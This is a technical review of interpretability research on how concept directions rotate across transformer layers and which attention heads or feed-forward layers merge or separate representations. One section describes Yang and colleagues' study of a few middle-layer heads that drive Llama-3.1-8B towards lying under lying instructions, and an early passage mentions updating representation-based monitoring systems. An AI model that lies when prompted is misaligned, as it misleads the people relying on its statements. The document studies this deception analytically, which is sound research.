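Henry found that a concept's direction turns by about 73 degrees, on average, over the layers where the concept forms. The model may be changing how it represents that one concept, or the layers may be turning the whole residual stream, so that every concept direction moves and the angles between them stay the same. Some of the 73 degrees may also come from the measurement itself.

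A falling cosine cannot separate the first two explanations. Suppose a rotation matrix Q carries every direction from one layer to a later one. For any two directions u and v,

(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix for any rotation. Every cosine within the layer stays the same, while each direction's cosine with its own earlier self, u · Qu, can fall to zero or below.

A rotation of the whole space is most a problem for Henry's account, because Henry compares a concept's direction at one layer with its direction at an earlier layer. Yang and colleagues compare the honest and lying directions at the same layer. A rotation shared by both directions doesn't change the angle between them, so it cannot have produced the reversal they found. Such a rotation also doesn't change the angles between states that Scott and colleagues and Haim and McNamee report, but a large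 component common to all states can distort those angles.

If the whole space turns together, developers could update every direction in a monitoring system with one rotation per layer, estimated from ordinary text. They would need labelled texts for every concept at every layer if each concept turns in its own way.

### Directions for risk-taking

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single direction controls both how a model describes its appetite for risk and how much risk it takes. They computed directions by nine methods in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some methods contrast instructions to take or avoid risk, some contrast descriptions of bold and cautious people, and two use the model's own choices in a card game. The directions that changed the model's choices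 were nearly perpendicular to those that mainly changed its questionnaire answers.

They also compared each direction with itself at other layers. The absolute cosine is about 0.5 between layers that are two apart, and close to the value for random directions between layers that are eight apart. This holds in all four models and for every family of methods. Noise in the estimates would lower the cosine at short and long separations alike, so it cannot explain most of the decline, although it may partly explain why the cosine is only 0.5 after two layers. The measurements come from a band around the middle of each model that only partly overlaps with the late layers.

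The relations between directions are much more stable across layers than the directions themselves. The families that two directions come from explain 60 per cent of the variation in their cosine within a layer, and depth explains only a further 4.5 per cent. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the space rotates as a whole, with the relations between directions preserved.

The data support a rotation of the whole space less firmly than they seem to. Most pairs from different families are nearly perpendicular at every depth, but so are random directions, and two directions could stay perpendicular while each turned independently. Pairs from the same family are more informative because their cosines are high and would fall if the directions turned independently. Those cosines rise between about a quarter and half of the way through the model, which a pure rotation cannot cause, and then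 level off. But the methods within a family are attempts to find nearly the same thing, so their directions would turn together even if only the model's representation of risk turned. A convincing test needs distinct concepts whose directions are clearly not perpendicular.

Kocielnik and colleagues add that averaging each direction over the layers before comparing two directions changes the cosines by a factor of about eight. They attribute this to the rotation, but a shared rotation should not have that effect. For example, if two concepts have a cosine of 0.5 at each of two layers, and both move into entirely new dimensions between the layers, their averaged directions still have a cosine of 0.5. A likelier cause is that the sign of the cosine differs between layers, since opposite signs cancel when the vectors are averaged but not when the absolute values of the cosines are averaged.

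One direction, derived from prompts that give the model a risk-seeking or cautious persona, hardly follows the pattern. Its versions 14 to 16 layers apart still have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5. This could happen even if only part of the direction stayed fixed. If the rest were unrelated from layer to layer, the cosine would equal the fixed part's share of the squared length, so a share of 45 per cent would be enough. This direction is also an average over the model's own responses, whereas most of the others come from the last token of the prompt, and that difference in method could matter as much as the concept.

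### Fitting one rotation to many states

The idea that the residual stream's coordinates change with depth dates back at least to the tuned lens of 2023. But the lens's translations can stretch and shift the states as well as rotate them, so their success does not show that the states rotate.

A more direct method is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Researchers collect the states of many tokens at two layers, subtract each layer's average, and arrange the results as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. They then find the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes ‖XR − Y‖. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, and may include a reflection. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. The remaining difference between XR and Y is change that a rotation or reflection cannot explain.

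Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, fitted a rotation to each layer transition in six instruction-tuned models while the models wrote code and translated between languages. The size of the rotation was nearly constant across depth, but the change that no rotation could explain was largest at the final transition.

The constant size may mean little. The usual measure is the distance between R and the identity matrix, which for a random d-dimensional orthogonal matrix is close to √(2d). If the tokens do not determine the fit well in most dimensions, the measure will stay close to that value at every layer, whatever the model does. Oskin (2026) reports in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that Bhattacharya and Kolli warn this could apply to their own figures.

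Oskin's own experiment is the best available test of shared turning. Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters from scratch. The rotation between neighbouring layers is fitted to about 250,000 token states in 768 dimensions, which is enough data to determine it well. The concept directions are not used in the fit. Oskin then applies the rotation to those directions and checks how closely the results match the directions measured at the next layer.

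The concepts turn by about 29 degrees per layer. Without any rotation, their arrangement in one layer explains 76 per cent of the variance in the next (R² = 0.76). Applying the shared rotation raises this to 93 per cent, so the rotation accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the remaining variance. A rotation fitted to one set of inputs works almost as well on another, which suggests that it depends on the layer rather than on particular texts. The 29-degree rotation is at a distance of 13.9 from the identity, well below the 39 or so expected for a random rotation.

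A layer can rotate the residual stream even though it only adds to it. Oskin approximates a layer's output as Ah, where A is a matrix and h is the incoming state, so the new state is (I + A)h. Suppose A rotates every state in a plane by 90 degrees within that plane and scales it by 0.55. Adding the result to the original state turns every state in the plane by arctan(0.55), or 29 degrees, and makes it about 14 per cent longer, so the angles between the states do not change. If A is symmetric and not too large, the layer stretches the space without turning it in this way. In Oskin's models, A is about as far from symmetric as a random matrix.

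*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a compatible result in two models. A fixed linear map explains most of each layer's update, and the rotation within that map accounts for most of the explained part. The remainder, which changes lengths or angles, is three to five times larger in the first layer than in any later one.

The result is different at the end of Oskin's models, where the answer forms. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation explains only 38 per cent of the change in the states, and 64 per cent of the final state is new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. The states also become 1.74 times as long, which a rotation cannot do. These figures are consistent with the layers keeping the old content at its original length and adding perpendicular content to it. The new content would then make up 1 − 1/1.74², or 67 per cent, of the squared length, close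 to the 64 per cent above.

So in these small models, much of the turning before the answer forms is shared, while the late layers mainly add something new. This is a reason for caution about extending the idea of a shared rotation to the late layers. Oskin goes further and says that the network does not perform rotation at any depth, which seems to conflict with the 29-degree shared turn. However, the two results concern different objects. Concept directions are differences between averages, which remove most of the content specific to a single token, whereas the 38 per cent refers to whole states over several layers. Only five of Oskin's nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model, and nobody has repeated the test in a model with several billion parameters.

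Different models use different coordinates for similar content. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the coordinates of nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, trained separately on the same data, differ by rotations that look random. Sparse autoencoders trained on one model fail on another, but a single fitted rotation restores most of their accuracy. Coordinates are less free to differ between two layers of the same model, because a layer that rotates the space has to cancel part of what the residual stream already holds.

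### What the Jacobians add

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that shows how a small change in the incoming state changes the outgoing state. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on a thousand Wikipedia passages. They describe the early layers as dominated by rotation and the late ones as nearly symmetric, which means the late layers mostly stretch or shrink the stream along fixed axes.

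The main measure is the overlap between the input directions a layer amplifies most and the output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

The skip connection explains most of this apparent support for the claim that directions settle late. Because each layer adds its output to the incoming state, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the layer's own contribution. Without the identity, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every layer. The layers' own computation therefore does not become symmetric, and late layers add less relative to the state they pass on. An untrained copy of OLMo was also nearly symmetric, with an overlap of 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training lowered these values to 0.65 and 0.86. Late stability is thus close to the model's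 initial condition, and training mostly adds the turning in earlier layers.

"Rotation-dominated" also does not mean that the whole space turns rigidly. A layer that reads from one set of directions and writes to another would score as low on the overlap measure as a rigid rotation would. A rigid rotation stretches every direction by the same factor, but in Llama's early layers the most amplified direction grows about a million times as much as the least amplified one. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers together, a small change at the input had an effect in only about seven effective directions out of 4,096, whereas a rigid rotation would have preserved them all.

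They also note that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues form complex pairs, each describing a rotation combined with stretching in some plane. This figure alone is not evidence of anything the model has learned, because a random matrix of this size would have only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, with nearly 99 per cent in complex pairs.

Jacobians and fitted rotations are not interchangeable. A Jacobian describes tiny changes around one input, whereas a concept direction comes from comparing many different inputs. Oskin measured a cosine of only 0.44 between a layer's average Jacobian and the linear map that best predicts the layer's output.

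### How fast whole states turn

The length of the residual stream complicates every comparison between layers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) gives an extreme case. When the researchers fed GPT-2 random tokens, the average state grew to 10.9 times its starting length after the first layer and about 110 times by the end. The cosine between the starting state and every later state was close to zero, which they took as a sign of dramatic change in the first layer.

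But perpendicular additions alone would give nearly the same cosines, 1/10.9 (0.09) after the first layer and 0.009 at the end. The same could be true of Henry's concept directions. A later layer could even read the original vector if its weights were sensitive enough to such a small component.

Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the growing length of whole states slows their turning through much of the model's depth, but not in the last few layers. Bhattacharya and Kolli report a similar pattern in their six models, where states typically move furthest, relative to their length, in the early and late layers and less in the middle third. If a concept direction does hold still in the last layers, it does so while the states around it are moving more than they did in the middle layers.

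A state can also turn very little while a concept turns a lot. Suppose a state consists of a fixed part of length 10 and a concept part of length 1, and the concept part turns by 90 degrees. The cosine between the old and new states is 100/101, an angle of about 8 degrees. Fernando (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B correlate highly between successive layers, but a concept could still turn a lot between those layers.

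Small turns can greatly affect the outcome. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) compares intermediate states in six models with their own final states and with final states from other contexts. An intermediate state soon becomes closer to its own final state than to the average alternative, but many individual alternatives are still closer, and their number generally shrinks with depth. In the paper's model of this process, gradual changes in direction can suddenly eliminate these closer alternatives.

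The effect occurs because cosines bunch together near zero in high dimensions. If 10,000 alternative endpoints have cosines with the current state that are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.016, about 1,600 of them are closer to the state than a correct endpoint with a cosine of 0.016. If the correct endpoint's cosine rises to 0.048, only about 13 are closer, although the state has turned towards it by less than 2 degrees. A slow turn is therefore poor evidence that a layer does little.

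### A component that every state shares

Anisotropy affects cosines between states even when nothing rotates. Suppose two states share a component of length 10, and each also has a part of length 3 at right angles to the shared component and to the other state's part. Their cosine is

(10 × 10) / (10² + 3²) = 100/109 = 0.92

Once the shared component is removed, the cosine is 0.

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews research that attributes much of this effect to a few coordinates with very large variance. One coordinate can be enough. For example, two unrelated states with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1 each have a length of about 64. If one further coordinate equals 64 in both, their cosine is about 0.5. Deleting such coordinates is not always safe, because some carry information about place and time.

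Centring subtracts the average state at each layer, which removes whatever is exactly the same in every state. Concept directions don't need centring, because subtracting one set of texts' states from the other's already cancels the average. But the shared component can be slightly longer in one set of texts than in the other, perhaps because the texts differ in length or in how common their words are, and neither subtraction nor centring removes that difference. If the directions for two unrelated concepts each have a part of length 0.5 along the shared component, and their remaining parts also have length 0.5 but are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the directions is 0.5.

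Anisotropy also bears on whether the senses of a word come back together in the late layers. Scott and colleagues' argument about crowding in the middle layers is sound in principle. If two states have individual parts of length 3, their cosine distance is 0.08 when their shared component has length 10 and 0.26 when it has length 5. The distance should therefore rise if the shared component shrank relative to the rest after the middle layers. Scott and colleagues saw it fall, and if the shared component did shrink, centring would make the fall larger. The argument fails if the shared component grows late at the words they studied. They could settle the point by repeating the measurement on their own states with centring, which requires only the average state at each layer.

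### Which inner product?

A cosine also depends on how one multiplies vectors. The ordinary dot product treats every direction in the stream alike, but the unembedding does not. In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product",

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ describes how the tokens' unembedding vectors vary. In their theory, two concepts that can change independently of each other are perpendicular under this product.

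The choice of inner product can change an angle considerably. The vectors u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. If the unembedding vectors have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the causal inner product gives a cosine of −0.8, or an angle of 143 degrees. The one-line proof about shared rotation also becomes more limited, because a rotation always preserves ordinary dot products but preserves the causal inner product only if it leaves Σ, the covariance of the unembedding vectors, unchanged. Under a causal inner product based on the last layer, a rotation of the whole space could therefore make concepts appear to move relative to one another.

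Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product has a practical advantage. They used concept directions from one language to predict the matching directions in another, across 17 models and four language pairs. Aligning the languages with the causal inner product beat ordinary alignment in 50.3 per cent of cases. Applying the same amount of stretching along random axes did about as well, at 51.0 per cent (p = 0.95).

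The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the particular axes of the causal inner product. But it measured transfer between languages, used a separate Σ for each language, and showed almost no gain from either version, so it cannot show which product is better for measuring turns between layers.

The paper also reports that, at the final layer, concept directions lie disproportionately where the unembedding vectors vary least. The causal inner product gives extra weight to these low-variance directions, so switching to it may change the angles between late-layer concepts more than the angles between random vectors. The tendency is uneven, and by one of the paper's measures it is practically absent in Llama-3.2-3B.

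Acharya and colleagues suggest that transformers may rotate meaning into these quiet regions. Their evidence is that concept directions in the final layer have a different geometry from differences between rows of the unembedding. This comparison does not show that anything rotated on the way through the model, which would require the same measurement at earlier layers.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

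The simplest test compares the cosines between concept directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers, which requires no alignment. Henry has directions for 17 concepts, which form 136 pairs. If the whole space turns, each direction changes, but the cosines of the pairs should stay the same. Pairs that start nearly perpendicular provide little evidence, so the test needs enough related concepts.

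Aligning the layers with a rotation before comparing them would show how far each concept turns on its own. The rotation must be fitted on texts other than those used to find the concept directions, because a rotation fitted to a handful of directions in thousands of dimensions can absorb nearly all of their shared movement and much of the noise. For example, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of logical deduction, fits a rotation from each layer to a target layer on a sample of the training data and applies it to separate validation data.

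With more than two layers, rotations fitted between pairs of layers can be inconsistent. For example, the rotation from layer 10 to layer 20 may not equal the rotation from 10 to 15 followed by the one from 15 to 20. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) avoids this by rotating all layers towards one common template. It applies the method to the signals that assign tokens to different subnetworks, but the method would also work for concept directions.

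The states have to be centred before the layers are aligned. In the example with a shared component of length 10 and individual parts of length 3, the shared component makes up 92 per cent of each state's squared length. A rotation that matched only this direction between two layers would therefore seem to explain 92 per cent of the squared length without aligning any of the concepts.

The last control is to measure a noise floor at every layer, which Henry did only where separation peaks. Estimates made from the same texts at both layers agree more than they should, because the residual stream carries the sampling errors forward along with the concept. It would be better to compute the direction at the earlier layer from half of the texts, rotate it into the later layer's coordinates, and compare it with a direction computed there from the other half. If the concept moves only with the rest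 of the space, the split-half agreements at the two layers give the expected cosine, as they did for Henry's directions. A cosine well below that would mean that the concept itself had turned.

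## Do a few attention heads do the merging?

Only attention heads and feed-forward layers change the residual stream, so when two representations move closer together late in a model, as Scott and colleagues found for the two senses of a word, the outputs of some of these components must have brought them together. Researchers often find that a handful of heads matter far more than the rest for a particular task, so a few heads may do the merging too.

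A testable version of the claim is that a small set of heads in the late layers, say 3 per cent, accounts for most of the narrowing of the angle between two concepts. If so, removing those heads should prevent most of the narrowing, and removing the same number of random heads from the same layers should not. The claim is wrong if feed-forward layers produce most of the change, if hundreds of heads contribute to it, or if the angle narrows just as much without the chosen heads.

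### Accounting for a change in angle

Let d(l) be the difference between the average states of two concepts' texts as they enter layer l. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

d(l+1) = d(l) + Σ δ(l, k) + δ(l, ff)

where δ(l, k) is head k's average output on the first concept's texts minus its average output on the second's, the sum runs over the layer's heads, and δ(l, ff) is the same quantity for the feed-forward layer.

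Each contribution has a part along d(l) and a part perpendicular to it. The part along d(l) makes the difference longer or shorter, and only the perpendicular part turns it. If p is the sum of all the parts along d(l), counted as negative where they shorten it, and P is the sum of all the perpendicular parts, the layer turns the difference by an angle θ with

tan θ = ‖P‖ / (‖d(l)‖ + p)

as long as the denominator is positive. Perpendicular parts can cancel. Suppose the difference has length 10, a head adds 4 units in some perpendicular direction, and the feed-forward layer adds 3 units in the opposite direction. The difference turns by 5.7 degrees. Without the head, it would turn by 16.7 degrees the other way, so removing the largest contributor makes the turn bigger.

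Merging involves the angle between two vectors, x and y, which can be the average states of two concepts or two concept directions before scaling. If a component adds a small vector a to x and b to y, their cosine changes by approximately

Δcos = (a⊥ · ŷ) / ‖x‖ + (b⊥ · x̂) / ‖y‖

Here a⊥ is the part of a perpendicular to x, b⊥ is the part of b perpendicular to y, and x̂ and ŷ are x and y scaled to length one. These changes add up across components, so the formula gives every head and feed-forward layer a share of the change. The formula fails for large additions. For example, a long vector perpendicular to both states has a share of zero, but adding it to both reduces the angle between them.

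Even a correct tally can make a diffuse effect look concentrated. If the shares of 1,000 heads varied at random around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their total would typically be about 32 in one direction or the other. The 30 largest shares in that direction would add up to about 68, twice the net change, because most of the remaining shares cancel. Removing those 30 heads would reverse the change and removing random ones would not, so this system would pass the test above. But those 30 heads would account for less than 9 per cent of all the movement, ignoring signs. A convincing result must therefore also show that the chosen heads account for a large part of the movement before cancellation.

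In most models, the sum for d(l+1) still holds with normalization. But normalization makes the components depend on one another, because removing one head changes the direction of the state and therefore the input to every later component. Gemma 2 models also normalize the combined output of the heads before adding it to the residual stream, so each head's contribution depends on the outputs of the other heads in its layer.

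### Why suspect attention?

A simplified form of attention provably draws tokens together. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski et al.) models the tokens of one text as points on a sphere. Each point moves towards a weighted average of all the points, with more weight on those nearby, and normalization keeps it on the sphere. If the learned matrices are all the identity, the points eventually converge to a single point under fairly general conditions. Before that, they form separate clusters that can last for many layers.

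Training seems to counteract this tendency. In informal experiments on GPT-2 Large with random weights, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by layer 5. With trained weights, the tokens stayed spread out and moved closer together only near the last layer. In a trained ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly, the tokens collapsed to a single point only when the model ran for more layers than it had in training. These models also contain feed-forward layers, so we cannot conclude from these experiments that attention caused the crowding.

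The theorem also does not directly apply here, because it concerns tokens that attend to one another within one text. The texts used to compute a concept direction go through the model separately, as do two sentences that contain "bank". Since a head cannot attend to tokens in another run, heads can bring the states from separate runs together only by adding similar vectors in both runs or by cancelling part of the difference between the states.

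Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, analyse a more specific case, a head that uses a single concept direction both to decide where to attend and to write its output. If s(i) is the component of token i's state along that direction, the head changes it to

s′(i) = s(i) + λ Σ w(i, j) s(j)

where the weights w(i, j) are the softmax of γ s(i) s(j) over all tokens j, and the positive constants γ and λ are the strengths of reading and writing. The researchers prove that the gap between any two unequal tokens always grows. After enough repetitions, however, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens. All the strongly activated tokens then receive nearly the same update, and the gaps between them become small relative to their size.

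A calculation with two tokens shows that a head can move them apart along the concept direction and reduce the angle between their states in the same step. With λ and γ set to 1, components of 1 and 2 along that direction become 2.73 and 3.88 after one step, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.15 while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.42. If each state also has a part of length 1 that is perpendicular to the concept direction and to the other state's perpendicular part, the angle between the states falls from 51 to 25 degrees.

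In the trained image and text models that Goldberg and colleagues studied, every concept has heads that read and write positively along its direction. About a quarter of all heads would do this if the signs were random, so the condition is easy to meet. The ablation results are more informative. Ablating these heads shrinks the gap between the most strongly activated tokens and the rest by more than ablating random heads does, so these heads help to separate tokens along a concept direction. The study did not test whether they also bring states closer in angle.

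### Heads that make a model lie

The most direct evidence that a few heads can change an angle comes from Yang and colleagues. They found that the directions separating true from false statements under honest and lying prompts go from parallel to nearly opposite. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the honest prompt and replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their average outputs under instructions to lie. The experiment used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each.

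Replacing most of the model's 1,024 heads one at a time barely affected the answer. The few heads with a large effect are concentrated in layers 13 to 15. The researchers then ranked the heads by this effect and replaced between 1 and 30 of the top ones together. Replacing a handful recovered most of the shift towards the lie, and the rotation between the original and altered honest directions increased with it. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

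This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads, but those heads are in layers 13 to 15, the middle of a 32-layer model, and they push two directions apart rather than merging them. The angle begins to widen at about layer 9, so these heads cannot have started the change.

The accounting also casts doubt on whether these heads do the turning themselves. If the replacement is an average over both true and false statements, which the paper does not specify, a replaced head writes the same vector for every statement. The replacement's only direct effect on the difference between true and false statements is then to remove the head's usual contribution. Most of the reversal would have to come from later components that respond to the inserted vector, with the heads passing on the instruction to lie.

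The experiment tests whether the heads are sufficient to produce the lie. Inserting their average honest outputs into lying runs would test whether they are also necessary. The random heads match the chosen ones only in number, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the chosen heads being in the middle layers.

### Heads that represent what different inputs share

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) comes closer to merging in the ordinary sense. It tests Gemma-2-27B on puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," to which the answer is Ottawa. The prompt never names the country that links each city to a capital. To find out which heads represent the country, the researchers took a head's output at the last token of a different kind of puzzle, such as one linking universities to telephone codes, and inserted it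 into a city-to-capital puzzle. If the output represents Switzerland and not the Swiss telephone code, the model should now favour Bern.

One pair of heads in layer 24 had by far the strongest effect. Replacing its output moved the expected capital into the model's ten most likely answers in at least 73 per cent of trials, and into first place in more than 40 per cent. Without the replacement, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The prompts in these trials contained 20 solved examples, and the effect was weak with only two. The smaller Gemma-2-2B has a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

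The two heads produce similar outputs whenever the country is the same, whether the prompt mentions a city, a university or a landmark. Adding similar vectors to different states tends to bring the states closer, so these heads may well merge inputs that share a country. But the researchers compared the heads' outputs with one another, not the states before and after layer 24, so we don't know how much the two heads contribute to any change in angle. Layer 24 is also only just past the middle of the model's 46 layers.

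It is also unclear whether these heads compute the country or only copy it to the last token. Feed-forward layers could already have produced "Canada" at the position of "Oshawa". The study found weaker effects for feed-forward layers than for heads, but it compared them only at the last token.

A separate set of heads, mostly deeper in the model, distinguishes puzzles about capitals from puzzles about telephone codes. Their outputs barely change when the researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that countries no longer match their capitals. These heads seem to represent the kind of answer the prompt requires rather than the specific answer.

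### How much each head adds to a concept

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a head-by-head count. In its main task, a reverse dictionary, Llama-3.1-70B receives up to 48 descriptions with their matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to produce "moon". From about layer 40 of 80 onwards, the states for different concepts vary most along directions that stay largely the same from layer to layer, and the team extracted a subspace that these layers share.

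The subspace affects the answer. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the new description and then restored only the part of the state that lies in the subspace. With 24 examples in the prompt, restoring it at around layer 42 recovered up to 98 per cent of the lost log probability of the correct word, and restoring it at layer 78 recovered 82 per cent.

Xu and colleagues then restored individual heads in the same way. When they corrupted the examples, the heads with statistically significant effects were in layers 17 to 40. When they corrupted the new description, these heads were mainly in layers 33 to 42, with another group in the last two layers. They suggest that this last group turns the concept into a specific word.

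Two measures describe what a head adds to the subspace: the squared size of its output there, relative to that of the states, and the cosine between the output and the states, taken over all the concepts together. In the early and middle layers, the heads that affected the answer scored higher on both than those that did not. In later layers, the relative size falls but the cosine stays high.

From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that earlier heads build the subspace and later layers use it. The accounting supports the claim about later layers, because an output that closely follows the existing arrangement of concepts mostly enlarges it without changing its angles. Late heads of this kind are therefore unlikely to do the merging. But the cosine is slightly inflated, because the state after a layer already includes the head's own output. A head whose output is a tenth of the state's length,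 and at right angles to everything else in the state, would score 0.1 instead of zero.

The evidence that earlier heads build the subspace is less direct. Those heads affect the answer, write into the subspace and lie at the depth where it appears, but Xu and colleagues did not report removing them to see whether the subspace still forms.

### Carrying a concept is not the same as building it

A removal test in the same model shows why this matters. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, mainly compare attention heads with recordings of human brain activity. The task is to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where B comes next, with words or symbols in place of the letters. The researchers scored each head on how consistently its output reflects the abstract pattern when the words change from English to German or to symbols, and when the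 answer format changes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the 150 highest-scoring heads, which they call concept heads, lie in layers 22 to 39 of 80, in the first half of the model.

Another group, the repetition heads, attends to the repeated items in a sequence. The top 130 lie slightly earlier, in layers 16 to 35. The more a head resembles this group, the higher it tends to score as a concept head (a correlation of 0.45). This evidence is consistent with repetition heads building the representation of the pattern, but does not establish it.

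But when the researchers removed those 130 heads, accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points and the representation remained. A classifier still identified the abstract pattern from the outputs of later concept heads every time. A perfect classifier score could hide a partial loss, but these heads also reflected the pattern as consistently as before. Other heads may have compensated, so repetition heads may still help build the representation, but correlation, similar depth and an effect on the answer are not enough to establish that they do.

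A head carries a concept if the concept can be decoded from its output. It builds the concept if later layers represent the concept less well when the head is removed. It merges two concepts if the angle between them narrows less when the head is removed. The pair of layer-24 heads in Gemma carries the country, and replacing the pair's output changes the answer, but nobody has shown that the pair builds or merges any concepts.

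Heads that strongly affect the answer are much easier to find. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the largest effects on the answer, 2.4 per cent of the total, reduced accuracy on the patterns from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Across 17 models, removing heads in order of this effect lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing them in order of how consistently they represent the pattern lowered it by up to 20.7 points more than random removal, and more heads had to be removed to reach that maximum. So the heads that represent a concept most clearly are generally not the ones that affect the answer most.

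These experiments also show why random controls are needed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 heads that attend to the odd item in a sequence lowered median accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50 per cent. Without the random comparison, the smaller drop could look like evidence that the heads attending to the odd item have a special role. Pinier and colleagues note that controls matched by layer would be even better.

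### What the last layers write

Feed-forward networks seem to contribute most of the answer in the last layers. Oskin applied the logit lens to each attention and feed-forward output, then measured the angle between the resulting token scores and the model's final logits. In the small 12-layer models tested, attention's output stays between 75 and 96 degrees from the final logits at every depth, averaging about 83. The feed-forward output stays near 85 degrees through most of the model, then falls to about 55 over the last four layers.

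The last few feed-forward layers also contribute almost all of the answer's logit, with about a third coming from the final one. Attention contributes almost nothing. Oskin applies the same final scaling factor to every output, so these contributions add up exactly to the logits.

Oskin argues that the vectors an attention head averages should not align with the final logits, because averaging would then mix one position's next-token prediction into another's. To test this, Oskin rotated these vectors 10 degrees towards the final logits, which increased the model's loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio was 84 at 20 degrees but fell to 16 at 40 degrees, because large rotations do damage in any direction. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the ratio was close to 1, so the extra damage comes from mixing positions.

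None of this rules out attention as the cause of merging. An output at right angles to the final logits can still turn a concept direction or bring two states together. Oskin says such outputs lie in a subspace that the unembedding discards, but a matrix that maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 token scores normally discards nothing. These outputs raise and lower the scores of other tokens.

A more relevant measurement is how much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to the turning of concept directions between neighbouring layers. Attention's contribution stays roughly constant across depth, while the feed-forward contribution grows. Oskin's figures for this growth are inconsistent. The text describes a rise from about a fifth of attention's contribution to several times attention's contribution, but a table gives a fourfold increase, which would leave the feed-forward contribution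 slightly below attention's. Oskin treats only the general trend as reliable, and it suggests that feed-forward layers become more important late in the model but doesn't show that they contribute more than attention.

Feed-forward layers write the answer here but had weaker effects than heads in Gemma-2-27B, possibly because the methods differ. Direct attribution credits whichever component writes the final vector, while patching credits any component whose replacement changes the answer. A head in layer 24 can influence the output of about 20 later feed-forward layers, whereas replacing only one of those layers leaves the others in place. Merging could work the same way, with feed-forward layers writing the vectors that bring two concepts together in response to what a few earlier heads supplied.

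Oskin also reports an extreme case of cancellation in models trained with a penalty that pushed every layer's output towards the final prediction. In these models, the feed-forward layers contributed +9,103 to the answer's logit and attention contributed −8,113. In ordinary models, the feed-forward total was +255. A list of the largest contributors would make both parts of the penalized models look indispensable to the answer, although their contributions mostly cancel.

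### An experiment that would test the claim

None of the studies described here attributes a late narrowing of angles to particular heads. Scott and colleagues measured such a narrowing, but they swapped whole states and did not examine individual heads.

Qwen2.5-32B is the best of the three models to test because its angle narrowed by far the most. The 15 layers counted as late contain 600 heads, so 3 per cent would be 18 heads. The measurements should stop before the last layer, where the angle widens again.

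The texts should differ only in a cue before the ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". With many sentences for each sense, one can average the states at the word, centre them and follow the angle between the two averages. One would then use half of the sentences to rank the heads by their share of the narrowing and the other half for the removal test, so that heads with a large share by chance do not count as a discovery.

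There are two ways to remove a head. The first replaces its output with its average over both senses, which eliminates the head's contribution to the difference between them. The second keeps that difference and replaces only the part of the output that both senses share, using the head's average output on unrelated words. Comparing the two would show whether a head merges the senses by cancelling what distinguishes them or by adding something they share.

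Each removal should be run twice. In the first run, all other components keep their original outputs, so any change in the angle comes directly from what the chosen heads write. In the second, later components recompute their outputs from the changed input. If the narrowing disappears only in the second run, the chosen heads supply a signal that other parts of the model use to merge the senses. If it disappears only in the first, the heads normally write the merging vectors, but the rest of the model can compensate for their loss.

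The controls should include random heads from the same layers with outputs of similar length, the 18 heads that most strongly push the senses apart, and the feed-forward layers, all given the same treatment. If removing the heads that push the senses apart increases the narrowing about as much as removing the chosen heads reduces it, the narrowing is probably the small net result of many opposing contributions. The experimenter should also record the next-token predictions, because a set of heads can strongly affect the answer but have little effect on the angle.

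## When do late representations come together, and when do they separate?

A model has to turn its last state into a prediction, so a natural guess is that late states come together when they lead to the same next token, even if the texts are unrelated, and separate when they lead to different ones, even if the texts share a subject. Researchers have compared, among other things, unrelated questions with the same answer, one concept in many languages, and one word in two contexts. The guess fits some of these comparisons better than others.

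### Different questions with the same answer

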